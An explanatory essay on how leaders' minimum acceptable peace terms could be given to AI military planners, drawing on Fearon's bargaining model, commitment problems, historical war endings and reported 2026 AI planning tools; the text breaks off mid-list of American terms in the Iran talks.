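# Specifying reservation points and acceptable settlements for AI war planners

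## What it means to tell an AI planner which peace terms are acceptable

An AI war planner is a computer system that proposes or chooses military operations in pursuit of aims that political leaders set. It compares possible campaigns by estimating how the fighting would go, the likely losses and expense, and where the two armies would end up. To rank the campaigns, it also needs a test of which endings are good enough, because many wars end in a negotiated settlement that gives neither side everything it wanted. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that about 60 percent of wars end in some form of compromise.

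In negotiation theory, a leader's reservation point is the worst peace that the leader would accept rather than keep fighting. Here "leader" means the person or group with authority to end the war on a state's behalf. Leaders seldom state their reservation point, because some have never worked it out and the others can usually get better terms by keeping it secret. Without it, an AI planner uses a substitute, such as an official war aim or a programmer's guess. If the substitute is too high, the plan calls for more fighting even when the leader could already get an acceptable peace. If it is too low, the plan stops the fighting on terms that the leader will refuse, and the army may by then have given up positions that would have helped in the talks.

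### A house sale and a war over a province

Suppose the seller of a house asks for $450,000 but would privately accept as little as $400,000. Below that, she would rather keep the house and rent it out. Her reservation point is $400,000, and because it is a number, it is also called a reservation value. The buyer would pay up to $420,000. Both of them prefer any price between $400,000 and $420,000 to no sale, and that range is the zone of agreement. If the buyer's limit were $390,000, the zone would be empty, and even skilful bargaining would not produce a sale.

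An outsider sees a seller's asking price but not the reservation point, which is the lowest price the seller would accept. The reservation point depends on what the seller could do instead of selling, such as renting the house out. If the rental market collapses, the seller's minimum falls, even though the house has not changed.

A side's alternative to a peace deal is to fight on. The value of fighting on is what the side expects to end up with if the war continues, minus the costs still to come, and its reservation point is where a peace offer is worth exactly that much. Terms can therefore be dreadful and still be acceptable in this sense. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the Finns went to Moscow in 1940 hoping to negotiate and had to sign a Soviet-drafted treaty unchanged. They disliked it but signed because refusing looked worse.

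Wars also involve more than one issue. Suppose that two invented states, Arvia and Beland, are fighting over a province of ten districts. Beland invaded and holds seven of them. Arvia's leader would settle for five districts, or for four if outside powers also promised to defend Arvia against another attack. Beland's leader insists on keeping at least six, and could live with the outside promise on that condition. A full set of terms, with one outcome for each issue in dispute, is a settlement package. Four of the possible packages look like this:

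| Package | Would Arvia's leader prefer it to fighting on? | Would Beland's leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia gets five districts, no guarantee | Yes | No |
| Arvia gets four districts, no guarantee | No | Yes |
| Arvia gets four districts, with a guarantee | Yes | Yes |
| Arvia gets three districts, with a guarantee | No | Yes |

A side's acceptable settlement set is all the packages it prefers to fighting on. The zone of agreement consists of the packages that lie in both sides' sets, and among these four only the third qualifies. If the two leaders had bargained over districts alone, they would have found no overlap, because Arvia needs five of the ten and Beland needs six. The guarantee makes agreement possible. A leader may also have an issue floor, which is the least he will accept on one issue whatever he gets on the others. If Arvia's leader will sign nothing that leaves prisoners in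 Beland's camps, no number of districts can make up for leaving them there.

Arvia's planner might have to compare two campaigns. A short offensive would probably bring Arvia from three districts to four with modest losses. A long one might bring it to seven, with heavy casualties and a real chance of failure. The short offensive looks incomplete if the planner's only instruction is to recover the province. But if the planner has Arvia's acceptable set, the short offensive combined with an offer of the third package may be the better plan, even though the military estimates are the same.

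Even people find it hard to tell from the outside which settlements a side would accept. According to *How Do Wars End?*, from the French defence ministry's research institute IRSEM, American attempts from March to May 2025 to broker a peace between Russia and Ukraine only revealed how irreconcilable the two sides' ambitions were. Russia wanted to go straight to a settlement on its own terms, while Ukraine wanted a ceasefire first and talks afterwards. The zone of agreement may have been empty. But ambitions are closer to opening demands than to reservation points, and a deal can be possible even when opening demands are far apart.

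### How war aims reach military planners

Military staffs had to plan for political endings long before anyone thought of giving the work to software. General Jim Mattis and the defence scholar Kori Schake write in the Hoover Institution's *Think Before You Act* (2016) that every campaign should start from a "clearly defined political end state". The strategist interviewed in RealClearWire's *Why America Loses Wars* (2022) argues that most countries never plan for the end of a war, and gives Japan in its 1904–05 war against Russia as one of the few exceptions. Japan's leaders planned in advance the negotiating steps that would end the war on favourable terms. Before the end of the 1991 Gulf War, officials under President George H. W. Bush saw that they needed such a plan but did not write one. They left General Norman Schwarzkopf to negotiate as he went along, and critics later blamed him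 for the settlement although the administration had approved everything he did.

Schwarzkopf could clear his decisions with Washington, but an AI planner that sorts through thousands of options overnight cannot refer each one to a president. Its standard for judging them therefore has to be set beforehand.

Doctrine does provide a channel for this. Under *JP 5-0*, the American doctrine for joint planning, planners translate national-level guidance into activities aimed at strategic and operational objectives and at "attaining the military end state". A change to *Joint Publication 3-0* (2006), the companion doctrine for joint operations, expanded the discussion of "termination", or bringing an operation to a close. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) gives the most recent full account of the channel and sets out each step.

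The process begins with the end state, a political statement of the conditions that make up "an acceptable concluding situation". For a NATO operation, this would probably come from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, and it should come well before governments commit forces. Strategic objectives follow from the end state. Some are military, and others are pursued by diplomatic, economic and information means. The political-strategic level defines the termination criteria, which are the conditions for ending the operation. The strategic command works these criteria into its concept of operations, and a planning directive passes them to the operational headquarters. Commanders there write them into their plans and use them in periodic assessments of progress. They are also supposed to keep checking whether the end state and criteria are still valid and attainable.

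NATO describes the end state, or "acceptable concluding situation", as a favourable, self-regulating situation that satisfies the overall political objective. In the house sale example, this is close to the asking price, although the word "acceptable" suggests a reservation point. It describes one good ending and leaves open which worse endings the political authority would still accept.

The criteria describe military conditions because a military headquarters uses them. NATO's examples of an objective are seizing a terrain feature and neutralising an adversary's force. Diplomats handle treaty clauses and work from other documents. A headquarters also has to be able to check its criteria month by month. Its staff officers can observe whether an enemy brigade has withdrawn, but not whether their president would trade a port for a security guarantee.

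NATO recognises that termination usually includes mutual acceptance of terms, as well as acceptable conditions on the ground, but termination criteria cover little of what the parties would accept. The article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that anyone ending a war must answer what the state seeks politically, how far it must or should go militarily to get it, and who will maintain the settlement and how. Termination criteria mostly address the military question. Arvia's criteria might require that its army has added a fourth district to the three it holds and that Beland cannot attack again for a year. Even if both conditions were met, Arvia's leader could refuse to sign because no outside power had offered a guarantee. He might also gladly accept an offer from Beland while the conditions were still unmet.

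Experienced officers cover much of this gap informally. They follow politics at home and can ask a superior what the minister would actually accept. Software has only the inputs it is given, so if those are the written criteria, it will rank campaigns by how well they meet them.

### What AI planning systems did in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran gave the public its clearest view so far of AI in the planning of a large campaign. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how they used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, the combinations of forces that carry out a raid together. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026), a digest of press reports, identifies the main system as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's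 AI model Claude. According to these reports, Palantir's programs identify and rank targets and recommend weapons, taking into account stockpiles and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. The programs also apply automated reasoning to the legal grounds for a strike.

Neither description shows a fielded system that holds a leader's minimum peace terms or any other settlement terms. This is weak evidence about classified systems, since a government that had given software its minimum terms would have every reason to keep that secret. The absence does fit the tools' reported work. Deciding which radar to hit first takes a commander's objective and a good deal of data, but the terms of the eventual peace have little bearing on it. They matter when somebody has to choose between another month of strikes and accepting a peace offer.

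It is also hard to see what anyone could have given an AI planner as acceptable peace terms in this war. The Week describes the war's "shifting justifications" and "mysterious end goals".

The reported tools are thus only partly planners, because they help carry out a campaign whose purpose and stopping point people decide elsewhere. Future systems may be less removed from those decisions. Foreign Policy predicts that over the next few years militaries will adopt AI agents, systems that take actions themselves, for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. An agent with authority over a sequence of operations would come much closer to making choices that depend on which endings are acceptable.

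### An exercise in generating peace deals for Ukraine

Researchers have also applied AI to peace terms, though mostly separately from military planning. The Futures Lab at CSIS does both, but CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* lists them as separate lines of effort. One covers command and staff work, wargaming and decision support. The other covers tools for mediators, such as software that tracks proposals across drafts or generates scenarios to widen the negotiation space.

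The Futures Lab's exercise on Ukraine dealt with peacemaking, and it shows what a language model can do without being given any party's bottom line. Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and their team collected the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, compiled by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, which they selected with Ukrainian researchers. They loaded both collections into Donovan, a data-analysis platform from Scale AI, and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and the language model writes its answer from them.

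The team deliberately asked the model first for features common to past agreements, then for the main points in the Ukraine articles, then for obstacles that might wreck a deal, and only then for three peace agreements of differing scope.

The minimalist agreement consisted of an immediate ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine, without security guarantees or international monitoring. The moderate agreement added a buffer zone, monitoring and a non-aggression pact, while Ukraine became neutral and recovered only part of its land. Under the comprehensive agreement, Russia left the disputed territories and recognised Ukrainian sovereignty over them, and the two countries signed a mutual defence pact.

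The labels rank the deals by scope, which has little to do with how acceptable they are. Under the "minimalist" deal, Russia would leave Ukraine in exchange for very little, at a time when, by the researchers' own account, it was hardening its demands. The team judged that the defence pact with Russia diverged from the preferences of many Western states and from Ukraine's stated wish to join NATO, and prompted the model for a fourth deal closer to Ukrainian interests. That version dropped the pact and left Ukraine free to join NATO later, but it also committed Ukraine to remaining non-aligned, and the researchers could not see how the two provisions were compatible.

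Between the third deal and the fourth, people, not the model, judged from public statements that Ukraine would not want the package, although its leader had given them no minimum. The new prompt then moved the terms in Ukraine's favour without identifying the point at which Ukraine's leaders would rather settle than fight. A deal can be better for Ukraine than the previous one and still be worse than fighting on. The exercise cannot rule out that the moderate deal, which gives up land, was already acceptable to Ukraine.

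CSIS acknowledges that models cannot by themselves align with their users' political and strategic goals, and that without precise prompting the scenarios risk defaulting to compromises that serve neither American nor Ukrainian interests. It recommends expert review and up-to-date information, including current negotiating positions. But negotiating positions show what each side asks for rather than the least it would accept, so better data on them would still leave the sorting of packages into acceptable and unacceptable to guesswork.

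### Three ways to state a bottom line

A leader can give the planner reservation values, which are numbers for the least acceptable result, either for a whole package or for each issue. A leader can instead rank complete settlement packages and mark the point below which continuing to fight is better. The planner can also learn the leader's preferences from past statements and from elicitation. In elicitation, the planner asks the leader a series of questions, usually choices between two packages, and estimates from the answers which terms are acceptable.

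Whichever method a government uses, its leader must compare a package of peace terms with the likely result of more fighting. The bargaining model of war provides a formula for this comparison.

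## How the bargaining model derives a reservation point

Many scholars now treat war as a failed negotiation, whereas they once explained it mainly by what the winner stood to gain, such as territory or status. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree at the outset on the result that fighting would produce, and scholars try to explain why they don't. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), this view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. The standard mathematical version comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). To show that an agreement is possible, Fearon had to work out the worst peace that each side should accept.

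### The derivation for a single issue

Two invented states, A and B, dispute a province that they can divide in any proportion. The whole province is worth 1. If A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x. For now, each side values a share at its size, so three tenths of the province is worth 0.3.

Fearon treats war as a lottery with an entry fee. A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Win or lose, A pays a cost c_A and B pays a cost c_B. A's value of fighting is therefore:

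p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

A should accept any share x above p − c_A and refuse any share below it. B wins with probability 1 − p, so its value of fighting is 1 − p − c_B. B should accept a deal if its share, 1 − x, is at least that large, which means A's share can be at most p + c_B.

Suppose that p is 0.6, c_A is 0.15 and c_B is 0.20. A's reservation value is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. B expects 0.4 − 0.20 = 0.20 from fighting, so it will concede up to 0.80 of the province. The zone of agreement runs from 0.45 to 0.80.

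The zone is 0.35 wide, which is the sum of the two costs. So as long as fighting costs each side something, there are settlements that both prefer to war, which is Fearon's central result. A's military strength affects where the zone lies but not how wide it is. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7, the zone would run from 0.55 to 0.90. That is why Lake and Wan write that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

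Lower costs of fighting narrow the zone. If both sides' costs fell by half, it would run only from 0.525 to 0.70. Wittman's *How a War Ends* (1979) reached a related conclusion about wars already under way: a reduction in hostilities can make a settlement less likely and so prolong the war.

Fearon wrote about states that had not yet started fighting. Once a war is under way, p and the two costs refer to the fighting still to come, and they change as the war goes on. Casualties already suffered are not part of the formula, however much they matter to a leader.

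The costs are also relative to the value of what is at stake. A c_A of 0.15 means that A's leader considers the costs of fighting the rest of the war as bad as losing 15 percent of the province. If the province mattered less to him, the same casualties would give a higher c_A and a lower reservation value. A planner therefore cannot calculate c_A from forecasts of deaths and spending alone.

### Why a zone of agreement does not guarantee a deal

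The two reservation values bound the zone but do not determine where in it a deal will fall. In Fearon's simplest bargaining game, A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. If A knows B's limit, A demands 0.80 and B accepts.

If A does not know B's limit, it has to guess how much to demand. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes on Fearon's model, gives a formula for A's best demand when A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With the numbers from the invented war, A's best demand is the entire province, which carries a 40 percent chance that B will fight. B's cost is actually 0.20, so B fights. A's expected result is then 0.45, although B would have conceded 0.80.

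If A asked B for its limit, B would have reason to understate what it would concede, so the planner needs an estimate of B's reservation value to decide what to demand. It needs A's own reservation value to judge an offer. If it confuses the two and aims for A's value of 0.45, it may give away up to 0.35 of the province that B would have conceded.

### Assumptions about the good and about risk

Fearon's argument requires the good to be divisible. If the whole province had to go to either A or B, neither outcome would fall between 0.45 and 0.80. He doubts that many disputes are like this, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

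The calculation above also assumed that every part of the province is worth the same to A. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, argue that states generally want only limited territory, because more land brings them little benefit or they would struggle to absorb and control it. They mapped territorial disputes from 1947 to 2000 and found that the size of a state's claim was only weakly related to its relative power and did not change even when that power changed dramatically.

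Suppose A wants only 60 percent of the province and puts no value on the rest. Getting that 60 percent is then worth the full 1 to A. If the value rises evenly up to that point, A's reservation value of 0.45 corresponds to 27 percent of the land. A planner that equated value with land area would hold out for 45 percent and might reject offers that A's leader would accept.

Fearon further assumes that leaders are neutral or averse to risk. A risk-averse leader prefers a certain half of the province to a coin toss for all of it. The lecture notes represent this by raising each side's share to a power. With an exponent of 0.5, half the province is worth about 0.71, so the certain half is much better than the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. With an exponent of 2, half the province is worth only 0.25, and the leader prefers to gamble. Applied to the invented war, with p and the costs unchanged,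 the method gives these results:

| Both leaders' attitude to risk | Exponent | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mildly risk-seeking | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

In the last row A wants more than B will give, so the zone is empty. The lecture notes use different odds and costs, but the pattern is the same. The zone survives mild risk-seeking and disappears when both sides are strongly risk-seeking. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

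Even if he is right, risk attitude matters a great deal to a planner. With the same army and the same costs, a cautious leader of A would settle for about 0.20 of the province, while a risk-neutral one would insist on 0.45. A planner that treats the cautious leader as risk-neutral will demand more than twice what that leader would accept.

### How rival optimism empties the zone

So far both sides have agreed that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6. In a real war each side makes its own estimate of p. A's minimum depends on A's estimate and B's maximum on B's, so the zone disappears once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined costs, 0.35 in this example.

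If A's leader puts A's chance at 0.7 and B's leader puts it at 0.5, the zone shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.70. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.4, A demands at least 0.65 and B offers at most 0.60, so no deal is acceptable to both, even though each leader is acting reasonably on what he believes. Fearon gives a more extreme example in which two players can split $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, neither should accept less than $30. If each is certain of winning, each holds out for $80, and no split satisfies both.

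Fearon finds this kind of disagreement between Russia and Japan before their war of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 90 percent, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances were 40 points apart, and a settlement acceptable to both could have existed only if their expected costs of war added up to more than 40 percent of the value of what was at stake.

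When an opponent refuses to back down, optimistic leaders should in principle infer that it may be stronger than they expected. Fearon writes that he does not know of a single clear case in which leaders lowered their military estimates for this reason, although they often revised their view of the opponent's willingness to fight. He also suggests that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. An AI planner could reduce this source of error by working through more of the complications. But it could also supply a precise and overconfident p, and any overestimate of p raises A's minimum by the same amount.

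### Several issues make the reservation point a boundary

Trager (2024) observes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that negotiations at the end of a major war cover so many issues that each side always trades some for concessions on others. To cover such trades, the model needs a common scale for different kinds of terms. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a way to build one, summarised in *Mediation with incomplete information*. The parties list the issues and the possible outcomes on each, then score every combination, for example by adding up the scores for the separate issues. Each side in a war can then compare any combination with continuing to fight.

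Suppose A and B also disagree over who gets a port and whether B will pay reparations. A assigns 0.5 of the total value to the land, 0.3 to the port and 0.2 to reparations. B assigns 0.3 to the land, 0.6 to the port and 0.1 to avoiding reparations. The winner of the war would still get its way on everything, so the value of fighting stays at 0.45 for A and 0.20 for B.

| What A gets | Value to A | Value to B |
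|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the land | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Half the land, and reparations | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 30 percent of the land, and the port | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| The port and reparations, but no land | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All the land, and reparations | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All the land, and the port | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A is indifferent between fighting on and accepting any of the top three packages, even though the packages look very different. All three lie on A's boundary, along with countless other combinations of land, port and reparations, so no single package is A's bottom line. Arvia's leader has the same kind of boundary, and would accept either five districts alone or four with a guarantee.

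If A's leader gives "90 percent of the land" as his minimum, he has named a point on the boundary. A planner that treats this as a minimum for land will reject the next three packages in the table. It will also reject 85 percent of the land with the port, worth 0.725 to A and 0.145 to B, but this mistake does no harm because B would refuse that package anyway.

When the sides value the issues differently, trading one issue for another can leave both better off. If A and B split every issue 60 to 40 in A's favour, the deal is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. If A instead takes all the land and reparations and B keeps the port, the deal is worth 0.70 to A and 0.60 to B. B's limit is also no longer a single number. B would have let A have 0.80 of the province when that was the only issue, but it refuses one package that is also worth 0.80 to A because it would lose the port.

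The parties can negotiate over which issues to include. James Sebenius, who studied a range of international negotiations, found that adding or removing issues can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of agreement. A planner that has only A's minimum for land therefore can't predict how the zone would change if B added a fishing treaty to the negotiation.

A total score cannot enforce a floor on a single issue, such as the return of all prisoners, so the planner has to check each floor separately before adding up the scores.

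### Giving the planner the inputs or the answer

The formula for a reservation point has three inputs: how much the leader values different terms, beliefs about how the war will go, and the costs still to come. A government can give its planner these inputs and let the planner calculate the reservation point, or it can calculate the point itself and enter the result.

Entering 0.45 as the reservation point is simple and leaves the judgement to the leader. But the figure is correct only for one forecast of the war and one way of fighting it. If the planner finds a better campaign, with a 0.7 chance of victory at a cost of 0.10, A's value of fighting rises to 0.60. A planner given only the 0.45 figure will still recommend accepting 0.50, which is less than A can expect from fighting.

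If the government enters the inputs instead, the planner can update the reservation point whenever the forecast changes. Military staff and software can forecast losses and the chance of victory, while the leader decides how much those losses matter. Suppose A's leader judges 10,000 further deaths to be as bad as losing a tenth of the province. If the planner forecasts 15,000 deaths and no other losses, it can set c_A at 0.15.

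A planner goes wrong if it treats a reservation point as an input and subtracts the costs of fighting a second time. Suppose A's leader says he needs at least 0.45, having already allowed for the costs of fighting on. The planner takes 0.45 to be what A expects to win before costs, subtracts the 0.15 cost, and gets 0.30. When B offers 0.35, the planner recommends accepting, although A's leader would rather fight.

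The same mistake can happen with news from the front. After a victory raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the leader raises his minimum from 0.45 to 0.55. If the planner receives the new minimum and then adds another 0.10 for the same victory, it will refuse an offer of 0.60 that the leader would accept. If it subtracts the effect of a defeat twice, it will settle for too little.

Whoever enters a minimum should therefore record whether it already allows for the odds and costs of the war, and which forecast it rests on. The planner can then check the leader's stated minimum against the one it calculates from those odds and costs. If it calculates 0.45 and the leader says 0.60, the planner should report the mismatch and leave him to explain it. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. He may be more optimistic than his staff, or care less about casualties than the planner assumed.

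A's leader may also have his own reasons to fight. Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single actor and sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Lake and Wan describe newer research on these incentives. If A's leader feels only a third of the country's costs, his c_A is 0.05 and his minimum is 0.55. The planner would then turn down offers between 0.45 and 0.55 that the country as a whole should accept. If a government enters the inputs, this is at least visible, because someone has to write down a figure for the costs.

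### Promises that one side may break

The values so far apply only if both sides keep to the deal. Suppose B offers A 0.55 of the province, above A's minimum of 0.45. A's leader estimates a 40 percent chance that B will rearm and attack again, which would leave A with about 0.25. The offer is then worth 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.43, so A should refuse it. If an outside power's guarantee cut the chance of a new attack to 10 percent, the same offer would be worth 0.52, and A should accept.

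The settlement package should therefore include guarantees, monitoring and enforcement, so that the planner can value them along with the land. If diplomats added them later, the planner could not distinguish an offer that A should refuse from one that A should accept.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war if they could rely on it, but at least one of them will later have reason to break it, and no authority above states can force it to comply. This can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly. If A is growing stronger, it can promise to limit its future demands, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, so B may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, B fears a future attack less than the peace it would have to accept by then.

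In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell calculates how large a shift in power must be to cause war. His model assumes that war destroys a fraction of the disputed good. If that fraction is one fifth, a declining state that cares enough about the future will fight once its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points, because even getting the whole good today would not make up for what it will lose later.

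Peace terms can themselves cause such a shift. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands were worth little, but Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A planner would have needed to estimate Finland's chances in a later war without the islands. If it had valued them only by area, it would have told the Finns to give them up.

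Powell argues that a commitment problem also explains the cases where risk-seeking leaders or an indivisible good seem to leave no zone of acceptable settlements. Instead of fighting, A and B could draw lots for the whole province at the odds of the war, 60 to 40, and both would prefer this to war whatever their attitude to risk. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than court but useless if the loser can ignore the ruling. The lottery fails in the same way, because the state that lost the draw would still have its army.

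Better information does not solve the problem either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. By the summer of 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate him if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that commitment problems explain why wars start but not why they stop. If two states could not trust each other's promises before the war, it is unclear why fighting would make those promises trustworthy. He concludes that wars caused purely by commitment problems must be rare and extremely destructive, because they would go on until one side could no longer fight. He also notes that states can make a deal more reliable, for example by staking their reputations on a formal agreement or paying the weaker side in advance.

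His objection concerns how often commitment problems cause wars. Whether they do so often or rarely, a planner has to estimate whether terms will hold, and it can look for his remedies in a package. An advance payment, for instance, is worth more to A than the same sum promised over ten years, because B cannot easily take it back.

Distrust can also be counted twice. If A's leader expects a 40 percent chance of a new attack, he needs a treaty that gives him about 0.58 of the province for the deal to be worth 0.45 to him. He may tell the planner that his minimum is 0.58. If B then offers 0.60, he would accept. But a planner that also discounts offers for the risk of a broken treaty will value this one at 0.46, compare that with 0.58, and advise him to keep fighting.

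## Why leaders' bottom lines are secret, unformed or ambiguous

The bargaining model can be used to calculate a reservation point, but a government that wants to give one to an AI planner has to get it, or the values behind it, from people. Secrecy is the familiar obstacle, because an opponent who learned the least a leader would accept could offer exactly that. A leader could in principle confide in his own planner, but that does not help if he has never worked out a minimum, if the people who share his authority disagree with him, or if his statements fit several minimums. Officials sometimes write down numbers that turn out to describe something other than a minimum.

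### A minimum that forms during the talks

Game theory usually assumes that each player knows how much he values every outcome and that these values, called utilities, stay the same throughout the game. *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (Iklé and Leites, 1961), a RAND Corporation paper, drops both assumptions. It replaces utility with a "disposition to prefer", a negotiator's own estimate of what he will choose when he has to. His Minimum Disposition is the least favourable deal that he thinks, at a given moment, he would prefer to no deal. The paper adds that these terms are often quite vague.

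Their example is a disarmament treaty in which only the number of inspections is in dispute. Blue wants many and Red wants few. Blue thinks it would rather have no treaty than one with 11 inspections, and that it would accept 13, but it has not decided about 12. It guesses that Red's maximum is between 18 and 21. Blue can still open by asking for 23, which it does not expect Red to accept.

Each negotiator then tries to shift the other's minimum. He can change the facts, for instance by advancing on the battlefield during armistice talks. He can explain what would follow from a proposed deal, or from having no deal. He can also persuade his opponent that a series of concessions deserves one in return. An opponent who comes to feel bound to reciprocate may accept terms he first found unacceptable, because refusing would now hurt him at home or spoil later talks.

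Iklé and Leites found examples in the Korean armistice talks of politicians changing what they would accept. Admiral Turner Joy, who led the United Nations delegation, wrote that one does not compromise with a man who insists that 2 plus 2 equal 6. Iklé and Leites reply that politicians often do, because negotiating leads them to accept 5, and that Joy's own account shows this happening.

Bargaining theory can explain much of the change in a leader's bottom line. A battlefield advance changes the odds of winning, and a persuasive explanation changes what a leader expects from a deal. The theory has more trouble with changes in how much the leader values the terms themselves. Fearon's formula takes that value as given, whereas Iklé and Leites expect it to change as the talks go on. They ask whether three more inspections are worth having 30 percent fewer of one's own nationals on the inspection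 teams, and they consider the answers to such questions unstable too. If a leader changes how much of one issue they would give up for another, every package that trades the two has to be judged again.

They offer definitions and apply them to existing advice about negotiating, but they did not measure how often or how far minimums move. They also leave open whether stable preferences are missing in political negotiations or exist without anyone knowing them. If stable preferences exist, a planner should be able to find them by questioning a leader patiently. If they don't, the planner's questions would help create the answers, and different questions could produce a different minimum.

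According to Iklé and Leites, governments often enter talks without being aware of their own minimum. Negotiators seem reluctant even to estimate the range in which a deal is possible, perhaps because an estimate would reduce their flexibility and make it harder to press the opponent. Instead, they estimate the likely result, and an obvious landmark can determine that estimate. If everyone expects a river to become the border, a less favorable border starts to look unacceptable.

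Suppose that in the invented war between A and B, a border along such a river would leave A with 0.55 of the province. When A's leader is asked for his minimum, he says "the river". Fighting on is still worth only 0.45 to him, so a planner that enters 0.55 as his minimum will reject every offer between 0.45 and 0.55, even though he has never compared any of those offers with continuing the war.

### Japan's council in August 1945

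Six members of Japan's Supreme War Council met in Tokyo on the morning of 9 August 1945 because they had to answer the Potsdam Declaration, in which the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. An atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima three days earlier, the Soviet Union had just entered the war, and news of the Nagasaki bombing arrived during the meeting.

All six members of Japan's Supreme War Council wanted to keep the imperial house. Foreign Minister Togo, Prime Minister Suzuki and Navy Minister Yonai were ready to surrender on that one condition. War Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff, Umezu and Toyoda, added three more: Japan would disarm its own forces, Japan would try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country, or would do so only in a limited way.

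The vote was tied three to three, and the full cabinet could not agree either. At a conference that night Emperor Hirohito sided with Togo, and Japan sent the Allies an acceptance with the single condition.

The camps differed in their forecasts as well as their terms. Anami and the chiefs of staff hoped that a battle on the home islands would cost the Americans so much that they would offer something better. Togo expected the Allies to break off contact if Japan sent four conditions. In terms of the bargaining model, the military men expected more from fighting on, and Togo expected the other side to concede less. Togo might have liked all four conditions as much as Anami did. A planner that recorded only "one condition" and "four conditions" would lose these reasons, and could not be used to work out which news should change whose mind.

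Averaging the two lists also fails here, because no one held a position halfway between them. Choosing the shorter list would have meant deciding the question the council could not decide, and Anami could have brought the cabinet down by resigning.

Japan's leaders had not settled the meaning of even the one condition they shared. Togo had proposed a reservation about the emperor's status under Japanese law. Before the note went out, Hiranuma, the president of the Privy Council, had it reworded to protect the emperor's prerogatives as sovereign ruler, a much broader demand. The Americans replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander and that the Japanese people would choose their form of government. The Supreme War Council split again over whether this reply met the condition. Hirohito had to intervene a second time on 14 August, and that night a group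 of officers seized the palace to try to stop the surrender.

### Agreements that a leader can get approved at home

Leaders who agree with each other may still need approval from people outside the negotiations. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with each other and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win the necessary majority at home, in a simple vote for or against, the "win-set". The vote need not be formal, since an army that has to carry out a withdrawal can in effect refuse to ratify it.

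A leader's win-set, unlike his acceptable settlement set, depends on what other people prefer and on the rule for approving a settlement. A government that needs two thirds of the votes therefore has a smaller win-set than one that needs half, even if the legislators' views are the same in both cases.

The Treaty of Versailles shows that the settlements a leader will accept can differ from those a legislature will ratify. In March 1920, 49 American senators voted for a version with added reservations and 35 voted against it, leaving it seven votes short of the two thirds needed. President Woodrow Wilson had urged his own party to reject that version. It still came closer to ratification than the one he had signed, which the Senate also would not approve. The United States stayed formally at war with Germany until 1921.

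Putnam's theory also gives leaders a reason to misreport their win-sets. Larger win-sets make a deal more likely, but a negotiator with a small one can truthfully say that his parliament will accept nothing less, and the other side may have to give way. A negotiator with a larger win-set can gain by making the same claim falsely. A planner that learns from speeches would mistake the false claim for a fact about parliament.

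Arvia's leader would accept four districts with an outside guarantee. If his parliament would vote down anything under five, a planner given only the leader's acceptable settlements could recommend a four-district deal that parliament rejects after the army has already pulled back. Surveys can help estimate what the public would accept, but that estimate should only supplement the leader's own answers.

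### What the Iran talks revealed about American terms

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by all but closing the Strait of Hormuz, until then the route for one fifth of global oil and liquefied gas supplies. American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April and parted without a deal. A White House official then listed the terms that President Trump considered non-negotiable, as Liptak, in *Deadlock on Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear stockpile led to impasse*, reported for CNN. Iran had to:

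- end uranium enrichment, the process that yields reactor fuel and, taken further, bomb material
- dismantle its major enrichment plants
- let go of the highly enriched uranium thought to lie underground
- accept a regional security framework that included American allies
- stop funding armed proxy groups
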